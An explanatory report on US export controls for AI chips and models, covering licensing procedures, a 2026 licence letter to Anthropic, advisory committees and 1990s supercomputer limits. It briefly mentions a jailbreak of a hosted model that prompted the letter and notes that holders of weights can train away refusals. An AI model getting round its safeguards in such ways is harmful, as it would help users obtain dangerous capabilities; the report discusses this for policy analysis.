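# Industry's role in government security reviews of AI models and chips

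## What governments judge when they review chips and AI models

Governments limit the export of some goods, software and technology because a foreign military or intelligence service could use them. Since 2022 the United States has applied such limits to advanced AI chips, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, and in June 2026 it applied one to AI models themselves. Officials deciding on a limit need to know what the product can do, and the people who know most about that usually work for the company that sells it, so officials routinely ask industry for help. People disagree about how far this help should go, and in particular about whether companies should have a standing role, meaning a continuing, formally defined part in the assessment rather than lobbying or occasional consultation.

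### How an export control works

An export control is a legal limit on sending something abroad, often enforced by requiring a licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, limits security controls to items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. It also requires full consideration of the effect on the US economy, so the security judgement includes a commercial question.

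A control is normally an entry on a list. According to the legal news site National Law Review, each entry has a classification number, technical specifications such as computing performance, and reasons for control, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries to see whether a sale needs a licence. For AI chips, the main specification is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip's TPP is above a set threshold, the exporter must apply for a licence.

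Some list entries come from abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its decisions are politically but not legally binding, and each government applies the lists through its own export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications under *Part 750* of its regulations. It examines the item, the stated end use, the reliability of every party to the sale and any available intelligence. Within nine days it must act on the application or refer it to other departments. The departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, and have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis, and one that misses the deadline counts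 as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board that the Commerce Secretary chairs, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent on checks on a foreign buyer or while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant. The company can present information in person to the Operating Committee and has 20 days to answer a notice that BIS intends to refuse the application, but only government departments vote.

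BIS can also act faster by imposing a licence requirement on one named company through what exporters call an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) permits this where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a prohibited use, such as work on nuclear explosives or missiles. An official may give the notice orally, with a written version to follow within two working days. The notice takes effect at once, so under the Bureau of Industry and Security text in force in 2026, a company that receives one while its goods are in transit may not proceed without a licence.

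The letter appeals to officials because it is fast. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that it lets BIS skip the usual rulemaking procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments. BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022 ahead of that October's general rule on chip exports to China, and it sent further letters in 2025 to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, according to *License to Model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer. But a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that a letter may bind one company while a competitor that received none is free to sell.

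On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used this instrument on a model developer. Its letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice and switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both the treatment of a model as a controlled item and the worldwide reach of the requirement unprecedented. The choice of instrument matters a good deal for industry's part in the process, because a published rule usually gives every affected company a chance to comment, whereas a letter leaves the department and the recipient to settle the matter privately.

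### Why a model is harder to judge than a chip

A chip's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, and its processing speed follows from that design. Two competent engineers will calculate roughly the same figure, and a buyer can check it. This lets the Bureau of Industry and Security have applicants calculate the total processing speed of the chips they want to ship, and it encourages them to submit supporting information. People who argue about chip controls mostly disagree about where the threshold belongs and whether processing speed captures what matters, and seldom about the figure itself.

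A model has no equivalent specification. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from them whether it can, say, break into a power company's network. Testers therefore give the model tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and count how often it succeeds. The count depends on how they word the instructions, how many attempts they allow, how much computing time they use and what tools they connect, such as a program that lets the model run code and see the result. A success shows that the model has the ability, but other testers or a different set-up might find abilities that a test missed, so the result is best read as a minimum.

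A model can also become more capable after the review, as users attach new tools or the developer trains it further. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train it too, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, reviewers also have to judge the safeguards that filter users' requests and the model's responses. A technique for getting around those safeguards is called a jailbreak.

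The June letter centred on a jailbreak of Fable 5. In Rozenshtein's account, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it gave a user the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic said it was narrow and turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. Such a wide disagreement about a chip would be hard to sustain for long, because someone could measure the chip. Assessing the jailbreak takes expert judgement about how severe the vulnerabilities were, how reliably the technique worked and what else it would have made possible.

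It is also not entirely clear whether controlling a model means controlling its weights, particular dangerous outputs, or any use of the running system. Rozenshtein finds that the weights fit existing law most cleanly, but ordinary customers of a hosted model never receive them. Remote use is harder to fit under that law. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if the underlying code or technology is not transferred.

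A list entry for models would settle some of this. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish thresholds once it has identified the technical parameters that cause concern, but identifying them is most of the difficulty. When Wassenaar members consider adding a dual-use item to their list, they ask whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, clearly specified which model weights it covered, based on the amount of computation used in training. However, that amount is only a loose proxy for what a given model can do.

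### Three questions and who can answer them

A review of a chip or an AI model has to establish the item's capability, military relevance, and foreign availability. A capability assessment determines what the item can do. Military relevance is how much that capability would add to an adversary's military or intelligence power, given what the adversary already has. Foreign availability is whether the adversary could get a comparable product from suppliers not subject to the control.

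A very fast chip may add little to a military that already has plenty of computing power, while a slower one may fill a gap. The risk a chip poses can also depend on its use. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. (The rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", following an executive order on terminology.) The bureau says this computing power could train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show a user, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat, even though the chips may be identical.

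The statute's policy section in the U.S. Code also addresses foreign availability. It states that one country's controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective, and that governments should limit their use to specific interests. When a control is imposed by a company-specific letter, the same reasoning extends to domestic availability, because the company's domestic rivals are also outside the control. Anthropic made this argument in June, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, switching off Anthropic's models denied an adversary little, unless the jailbreak gave access to more than those vulnerabilities.

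Companies clearly know more than governments about the capabilities of their products. A chip designer knows how its chips perform on particular kinds of calculation, how many could work together and how easily an engineer could undo a deliberate limit on their speed. A model developer has training records, internal test results, unreleased versions and logs of what customers do. Outsiders with time and access can reproduce some of this information through testing, but much of it can come only from the company.

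Governments, by contrast, know more than companies about military relevance. They learn from intelligence which weapons programmes a country is running, what is holding them up and which innocent-looking buyers are fronts for army laboratories. For emerging technologies, the same title of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Secretary to consider threat information from the Director of National Intelligence when reviewing a licence application. A company without access to such material can only make an informed guess about what a foreign military would do with its product. Intelligence alone is not enough, because an analyst who knows that a missile programme is short of simulation capacity may still need an engineer to say how far a given chip would relieve the shortage.

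The law provides for some sharing of information between government and industry. When the government identifies emerging technologies to control, it must draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment and its industry advisory committees. At least half the members of the committee on emerging technology and research should hold security clearances, so that officials can show them classified material. A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Compliance assistance*, lets the government clear company staff and share secrets with them for the narrower purpose of helping companies obey the controls, for example by recognising a dangerous customer.

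Companies and governments know different things about foreign availability. Companies study their rivals' products and notice when they lose a sale, while governments may know about covert purchases and production that never reaches the open market. Sellers also have a clearer reason to slant their answers on this question than on any other, because a finding that substitutes exist is an argument for lifting the control.

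### How far industry can take part

Proposals for "industry participation" range from filling in a form to holding a vote. It helps to separate five degrees, in order of how much of the judgement passes out of the government's hands:

1. Supplying data. The company provides facts and officials draw the conclusions. An applicant's performance figure for a chip is an example.
2. Advising. Company experts give their opinion of what the facts mean or what a control would do. Officials can disregard it.
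3. Running tests. The company produces the finding about capability, and officials decide whether to rely on it. The product need not be its own: the jailbreak that led to the June letter came from another company, reportedly Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.
4. Helping to write the criteria. The company has a hand in choosing what to measure and where the threshold lies, which affects every later case.
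5. Sharing in the decision. The company, or a body that companies run, has a vote, a veto or the power to approve.

Any of these roles can be standing or one-off. A company might also reasonably have a larger role in one question than in another, such as running capability tests but having no say on military relevance. The gap between supplying data and running tests is much wider for models than for chips. BIS can check a chip maker's speed figure against the design. But a developer's report that its model failed a hacking test depends on many choices about prompts, tools and effort, and an official who did not see those choices made has to trust the developer a good deal.

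That trust makes conflicts of interest important. A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could sway someone's judgement on a matter they advise on or decide. It exists even if their judgement isn't swayed, and a person with a conflict may still be right. The stake can favour tighter controls as well as looser ones. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a debate in which Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, argues that tighter chip controls would speed up China's self-reliance, while Anthropic wants them tightened to preserve the US lead. Nvidia would sell more chips if Huang's view prevailed, while Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors if controls were tightened. These stakes don't refute either argument, but officials should know about them before relying on either company's assessment.

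Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribery or an official's conflict of interest can cause it, but it can also happen when everyone acts in good faith. An agency that gets nearly all its technical information from the companies it regulates may come to see the problem as they do. Capture also remains possible when companies have no formal role. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. Yet Rhodium Group also cites reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under scrutiny for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. One reported contact is far from proof of capture, but Nvidia would not have needed a formal role to make it.

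## Arguments for and against a standing role for industry

Companies already supply data and lobby, so the dispute is over whether they should have a regular, formal role in the assessment. An argument for asking companies for advice may be far too weak to justify giving them a vote.

### The case for a standing role

Companies learn about a new capability before anyone else. A developer tests a model for months before release, and a chip designer settles on a design long before the chip ships. Officials may not learn of the product until the company announces it, and may then have to draft a control in a hurry. A speaker quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say* (2025) urged BIS to work with industry on new chip controls so that the government gets them "right the first time".

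A critic can answer that this is only an argument for disclosure. The government could require early notice and test results without giving the company any say in how to interpret them. This is a good argument against giving companies a vote, but a weaker one against giving them an advisory role. Officials can't demand a test result they don't know exists, but an engineer who works with them regularly will sometimes tell them what they should have asked for.

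BIS is also short of staff who could do the reviews without industry. Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that longtime senior officials have left, some with encouragement, and taken their expertise and institutional memory with them. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter that raised the bureau's staffing, enforcement and slowdown in writing rules, and cited press reports of dysfunction and low morale. Hiring replacements is hard because AI companies pay specialists far more than the federal salary scale allows.

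An alternative to relying on company advisers is to rebuild the agency. In *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), published by her office, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House committee that oversees export controls, blames much of the dysfunction on the leadership's distrust of career staff and calls deep technical expertise essential to good regulation. If she is right, bringing in company advisers would not fix the underlying problem. The agency would also have few people left who could tell when the advice was slanted. But rebuilding takes years, and officials have to judge new chips and models in the meantime.

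Companies complain that badly drawn thresholds harm lawful trade without stopping the buyers they target. A limit on one specification can block a harmless product that scores high on it, while a foreign army gets the computing power it needs from several slower products. Export Compliance Daily quotes Laird, a consultant with more than 30 years' experience, as calling it "unrealistic" to expect every company to comply thoroughly with hundreds of pages of chip controls. People who make and ship the goods could catch some of these mistakes while the rules are still in draft.

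Companies would mostly catch mistakes that make a rule too strict, though. A company will quickly report a threshold that blocks harmless sales, but it has little reason to report one that lets a dangerous product through. Officials who rely on industry to correct their drafts should therefore expect the corrections to loosen the rule more often than they tighten it, even if every correction is accurate.

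A standing role could also make industry's influence more visible. Companies will try to influence decisions anyway, as Nvidia's reported contact with BIS over the Megaspeed investigation suggests, and a committee with named members and written minutes at least leaves a record of who gave what advice. This is probably the best argument for a formal channel over an informal one, but it depends on the channel being open. BIS takes regular advice from technical advisory committees, chartered groups of industry and government members. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that the bureau had begun restricting their public sessions. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) exempts that committee, as the 2018 export control act requires, from several provisions of the Federal Advisory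 Committee Act, including those on open meetings and public records.

Secrecy of this kind may be necessary where members see classified material, but the committees could still report to Congress. Congress Docket's *Export control technical advisory committees* summarizes a House bill, H.R. 8284, that would require the committees to send Congress their minutes within 30 days. The minutes would not cover private phone calls, so a company with a seat could keep lobbying as before unless officials also had to log those contacts.

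### The case against

One argument against a standing role is that companies gain from lenient reviews of their own products. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. An engineer whose employer makes such a chip has a large stake in any assessment of how much it would add to Chinese military power. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, raises a similar objection about model developers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), arguing that nobody will trust the leading AI companies if they alone define safety, choose what to measure and pick the judges.

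Defenders of a standing role can reply that officials know which outcome a seller favours and can discount its advice. Excluding everyone with a stake would also remove most of the people who understand the product. Researchers have used drug advisory panels to measure how much a stake affects an adviser's judgement.

Companies can also profit from strict rules. A complicated requirement may take up some of a large company's lawyers' time but keep a start-up out of the market. Laird observes that big companies can afford the staff to interpret the chip rules, while smaller ones struggle. A large company that helps write the criteria might therefore accept a burden it could easily avoid, because its rivals would find it heavier.

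*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator could be captured by AI companies or by other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, and gives this as a reason to prefer private governance. The warning is fair, but the case for private governance is weaker for export controls, because a private body would lack the intelligence information needed to judge military relevance. Mixed membership seems a better remedy. H.R. 8284 would divide each committee equally among national security experts, industry specialists and academics, and Nguyen would include public-interest groups and companies that use AI alongside the developers.

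Another objection is that a standing role for industry could expose trade secrets. A useful assessment may draw on unreleased designs, failed safety tests and customer names, all of which would be valuable to competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires its committee members to keep internal deliberations strictly confidential, and H.R. 8284 would add mandatory nondisclosure agreements. These rules can stop members from passing on a rival's plans, but members may still be influenced by those plans when developing their own products. Regular meetings among competitors also raise antitrust objections. Officials can avoid much of the difficulty by asking company experts how to run a test but keeping each company's results within the government.

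Officials may also come to depend on the companies they oversee. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on using competing private regulators for AI, points out that people qualified to regulate an industry are often also qualified to work in it. Regulators and industry staff share training and contacts, and may come to share a convenient view of the risks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that regulatory capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, industry knows much more than its regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for advanced AI. A defender of a standing role might say that officials already depend on industry, and that a standing body could at least expose them to several companies at once. Whether this helps depends on how much those companies disagree.

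The last objection is that a standing role for industry blurs responsibility. If a company helps to set a threshold and a chip below it turns up in a weapons laboratory, officials can say that they followed expert advice and the company can say that the government decided. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the White House's agreement with AI companies lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Clear records partly answer the objection about responsibility. A department that recommends denying an export licence already has to give reasons and cite the law, and officials could do the same whenever they accept or reject a company's advice. But if a company had a vote, it would share responsibility for the decision however well the reasons were recorded.

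### Companies want different things

Companies in the industry have differing interests, which several of these arguments overlook. Nvidia and Anthropic take opposite sides on chip exports to China, each in line with its commercial interest. Anthropic is a closed-model developer, meaning it sells access to its models but doesn't release their weights. Export limits hold back such a company's foreign competitors and may also leave more chips for it to buy at home.

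A closed-model developer that favours controls may not want them on its own product. It could lose foreign customers, and a worldwide licence requirement can shut down its service, as Anthropic found in June. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule covered advanced chips and certain model weights in a single licensing framework, so it would have affected the developer through both.

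Licensing is a greater threat to open-weight developers, who publish their weights for anyone to download, than to closed-model developers. An open-weight developer can't check the nationality of everyone who obtains a copy, or take the copies back, so a requirement like the one in the June letter would amount to a ban on publication. A closed-model developer can cite a rival's published model as proof that controls on its own models are pointless, or it can call open publication dangerous and ask for controls there.

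Some companies have several of these interests at once. Google, for example, designs AI chips, sells access to closed models and releases open-weight ones. Its position may differ from rule to rule, and perhaps between divisions of the company.

### A model of interested advice

Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser with a known stake in the decision. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, an expert knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't, sends a message about it, and is affected by the resulting decision. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the message has no direct effect on the expert's payoff and nobody can check it.

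Suppose a government has to set a limit on chip exports between 0, the strictest, and 1, the loosest. The right limit is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The seller knows the right limit and always wants one that is 0.1 higher. Each side measures its loss by the square of the distance between the limit chosen and the one it wants, so large misses count for much more than small ones.

Officials cannot rely on exact figures from a seller that wants a limit 0.1 higher than the right one. If officials believed its figures, a seller that knew the right limit was 0.5 would report 0.6 and get that limit. If officials subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the seller would add 0.2 instead, and no exact figure would be credible.

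Vaguer advice can work because it leaves the seller only one way to exaggerate, and that exaggeration is too big to help the seller. If the seller can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", officials choose the middle of the range they hear, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the right limit is 0.2, the seller would like 0.3, so it does better to say "below 0.3" honestly, because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65 is. The dividing line is at 0.3 because when the right limit is exactly 0.3, the seller wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices.

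According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the seller's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the difference is 0.4, so two messages divide the scale into ranges of 0.3 and 0.7. There is no room for a third message, because the top two ranges would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long, and the whole scale is only 1. With a bias of 0.25, the upper of two ranges would have to be longer than the lower by the length of the whole scale. That leaves no room for the lower range, so the advice conveys no information.

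Wolitzky's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that the government's expected loss equals the uncertainty that remains after it hears the message. Without advice, the government would choose 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. With two possible messages, the error falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The same arithmetic gives the error for other biases and for the case where the government lets the seller choose the limit.

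| Seller's bias | Most messages the government can believe | Expected squared error with advice | Error if the seller decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |

Biased advice is thus well worth having when the bias is small, and reducing the bias makes it better. The seller also suffers when officials guess badly, so it has some reason to welcome rules that make it more believable. The final column weakens the case for letting companies advise but never decide. A seller with the power to choose uses everything it knows and errs by only 0.1 each time, whereas an adviser has to be vague to be believed. The government would do better to ignore the seller and choose 0.5 only when the bias exceeds about 0.29.

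*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments whose results roughly match the theory. Senders conveyed less information as their interests moved away from the receivers', and average payoffs were close to the predictions, although senders revealed more of the truth than purely self-interested players would.

### Checkable claims and opposed experts

The result changes a great deal if officials can check what the company tells them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, can withhold facts but can't misreport them. If the decision-maker can tell that something is missing, the best policy is to assume the worst about it. Firms with good results then disclose them to avoid suspicion. The firms that stay silent look worse on average, so the best of those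 disclose too, and this continues until no firm benefits from staying silent.

Officials can check what industry tells them about chips, since an engineer can verify a speed figure. To judge claims about a model, they would need to know which tests the developer ran. If a developer ran forty hacking tests and reported only the ten its model failed to complete, the model would seem safe to an official who didn't know about the other thirty. Requiring developers to register tests in advance might therefore be more useful than giving industry a seat on a committee.

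A second expert can also help if the government picks the right one. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second never helped when both were biased in the same direction, but it always helped when their biases were opposed, and an extended debate with rebuttals could then bring out the whole truth. On chip exports, officials would learn more from hearing a chip seller and a closed-model developer answer each other than from hearing two chip sellers. The same pairing may be useless on model licensing, where both companies could want the government to stay out. A committee with fixed membership will therefore be balanced on some questions and lopsided on others.

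### Where the model fits poorly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert knows the right answer, but a chip company usually has to guess at a chip's military relevance. The standard version also assumes that the decision-maker knows exactly how biased the expert is, which is a strong assumption about a company such as Google. The model reduces the decision to one number, while a real export control involves several specifications, a list of countries and a judgement about foreign suppliers.

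Misleading officials also carries risks for a company. Lying in a licence application is illegal, and officials who catch a company exaggerating may give its advice less weight for years. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the standard theories as two extremes, since lying is impossible in Milgrom's and carries no penalty in Crawford and Sobel's. Most dealings between companies and officials probably fall in between. These risks somewhat favour a standing role, because a company that expects to return next month has more to lose from a false statement than one that officials consult only once.

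The model's least realistic assumption is that a limit that is too loose does as much harm as one that is too strict by the same amount. A government that refuses a sale can often allow it later, though the customer may have found another supplier by then. But it can't recall chips from a foreign military or delete every copy of an AI model's weights. If errors on the loose side do much more harm, letting the seller decide has less of an advantage, and may have none, because the seller's errors are all on that side.

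## Commerce's technical advisory committees and the supercomputer limits of the 1990s

Company engineers have served on the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees since the 1970s, which is industry's oldest standing role in US export control. The committees can advise on a control but cannot vote on it. One committee dealt with computers. The government also commissioned an outside study on computers in the 1990s, so the committee's advice can be compared with the study's.

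### How the committees work

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*, any maker of a controlled product can ask for a technical advisory committee. The bureau must agree if the product is hard to evaluate and a large enough share of the industry wants a committee. Three producers can meet the second condition if they account for 30 percent of US output by value, so a few big companies in a concentrated industry could meet it without support from others.

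The Commerce Department chooses the industry members of its technical advisory committees from a list of nominees and tries to balance them by company size, location and product line. They serve without pay, for at most four years in a row, alongside members from interested government agencies. The members elect their own chair, but a government employee approves the agenda, must attend each meeting and can end it.

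The Commerce Secretary appoints all the members and can dismiss them at will. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025), which governs the computing committee, allows up to 60 members and requires them to qualify for a Secret clearance. The bureau's August 2026 charter for the emerging technology committee allows up to 50 members. They need either a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence or the Energy Department's Q clearance, though anyone still waiting for clearance can attend the unclassified parts of meetings. On both committees, company members sit as representatives of an interest, so the conflict-of-interest rules for government staff don't apply to them.

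The computing committee may advise on technical specifications, foreign availability, changes to the control list and new regulations. Its remit therefore covers capability and foreign availability directly, and military relevance more loosely, through an instruction to project how technologies will affect national security, the defence industry and the competitiveness of the US economy.

Both charters describe the committees as "solely" advisory. Neither the charters nor the supplement obliges BIS to follow a recommendation or explain why it rejected one. The committees' one stronger power comes from Part 768 of the regulations, which requires BIS to investigate and report back if a committee certifies that a controlled product is available abroad. The statute behind the emerging technology committee, as FindLaw reproduces it, also requires the government to include that committee's findings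 in an annual report to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security supplement also expressly preserves every company's right to discuss export controls with the department privately.

Meetings are open to the public by default, but officials can close any part that deals with secrets. For the emerging technology committee's meeting on June 2, 2026, the notice in the Federal Register (2026) scheduled 15 minutes for the public and up to six and a half hours for the closed session. Officials justified the closure by citing trade secrets and the harm that early disclosure could do to planned controls. They also encouraged participants to name technologies that the government should control but doesn't.

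### Who has sat on them, and whether they still meet

Chip companies have long been on the computing committee. In July 2004 it welcomed members from Intel and the chip-design software company Synopsys, and a Qualcomm engineer returned, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee* (2004). In 2007 the members re-elected both chairs, one of whom was Henry Brandt of IBM, according to minutes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007).

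In March 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* page listed ten members. Four worked for Qualcomm, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin. The other six were university professors, one of whom was also an executive at a technology company. Neither Nvidia nor any leading AI developer had a seat, though these companies are at the centre of today's disputes. Their absence reduces the committee's conflicts of interest over AI chips and models, but it also leaves the committee less informed about them.

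The committees also began to meet less often and less openly. Export Compliance Daily found in September 2025 that the public sessions of the last five meetings had each lasted under a minute, with every outside line muted, whereas sessions in June had run for hours. Observers traced the change to a public session that June, when a BIS employee alarmed exporters by mentioning a planned rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

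People who had used the open sessions disagreed about their value. One former official recalled useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had dialled in, and said such outsiders asked questions that the sworn-in members might not have. Laird, the consultant, was less sure. She said that senior officials rarely came, and that she never heard back about her request in June that BIS replace or formally revoke the AI Diffusion Rule.

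The 2025 calendar on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page shows that the computing committee met in April and August. BIS cancelled all seven meetings scheduled after September 10, across six committees. The government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 may explain six of the cancellations, but not that of the December 9 meeting.

William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, wrote in spring 2026 in *Management Matters*, published by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that the bureau's leaders had let the committees "lie dormant" and told staff not to keep up contact with companies. In his account, the one reliable way to get action on a licence was for a senior company official to meet the under secretary in person. If so, closing the formal channel mainly reserved industry's access for companies whose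 executives can get such a meeting.

By late November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings and only two committees, the emerging technology committee and a new one on deregulation and simplification. The new committee's page, *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)*, gave its members as "Coming soon". The computing committee was no longer listed, although its charter was due to run until June 2027.

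Some members of Congress want to bring back a technical advisory committee for computing. A House bill, H.R. 8284, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), would require eight committees, including one for computing that covers semiconductors and AI. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill of the same name in June (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

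### How officials measured a supercomputer

In the 1990s, officials worried about supercomputers, which can simulate nuclear explosions and help design missiles. They ranked these machines by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

An exporter calculated a machine's CTP from its design. The exporter first rated each processor by the number of operations it could perform per second, with less credit for operations on shorter numbers. A 32-bit operation, for example, got two-thirds of the credit of a 64-bit one. The exporter then added up the ratings. If the processors shared one memory, the first counted in full and each additional one at 75 percent, because processors working together lose some time to coordination. A shared-memory machine with eight processors of 1,000 MTOPS each therefore scored 1,000 + (7 × 750), or 6,250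 MTOPS.

The MTOPS rating gave officials a number they could check without running the machine. But *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, notes that a computer's actual speed varies with the task. A buyer could also add processors after the computer had been exported. Two more would raise the eight-processor machine to 7,750 MTOPS.

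### The 1996 tiers and the Stanford study

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and set separate limits on computer exports to each. The limits for Tier 3 depended on the buyer as well as the computer.

| Tier | Examples | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None at any speed |
| 2 | South Korea, South Africa, most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
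| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for all others |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Near-total ban |

The numbers drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Its method for setting a limit used a floor and a ceiling.

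The floor for export licensing is the speed of the fastest computers that a government can't realistically control. Computers are hard to control if they are small and cheap, dealers sell thousands of them, and owners can upgrade them without the manufacturer's help. A licence requirement below the floor burdens honest exporters but doesn't stop a determined buyer from getting the machine.

Military needs determine the ceiling for a speed limit. Analysts list the important military tasks that require a fast computer and find the slowest machine that can do each one. A limit above that speed doesn't protect the task. A worthwhile limit has to lie between this ceiling and a floor that rises as ordinary computers improve. Once the floor passes the speed that a task needs, export controls on hardware can no longer keep that task out of reach.

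Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many of the US military applications they examined ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, and others on machines of 10,000 or more. The administration's limits of 7,000 and 10,000 correspond closely to these figures, but its 2,000 limit for military buyers in Tier 3 was well below the floor. By the study's reasoning, a Chinese weapons laboratory could probably have obtained a faster machine through a civilian buyer, though the rule still made it illegal for a US company to knowingly sell it one.

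The method has an advantage over a general plea for looser or tighter rules because others can check each part of it for errors. For example, an engineer can dispute how easily a machine can be upgraded, and a weapons scientist can dispute how much speed a simulation needs.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

In September 1998, Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published two reports, *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* and *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability of High Performance Computers*. It found that the Stanford study had been a key element in the 1996 decision and that the study had two serious gaps.

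GAO's first finding, on the floor, was that the study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that machines at these speeds could not be controlled. US companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market for such computers and had to obey US rules wherever they operated. Three Japanese companies were serious competitors, but two of them told GAO they had made no sales to Tier 3 countries. Russia, China and India also built computers, but apparently with limited capabilities. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

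These findings don't entirely contradict the study. Goodman and colleagues asked whether US-made machines would leak, while GAO asked whether foreign companies sold substitutes. A computer can be easy to smuggle even if only Americans make it. The difference matters for policy because better enforcement can reduce smuggling but can't prevent a foreign rival's lawful sales.

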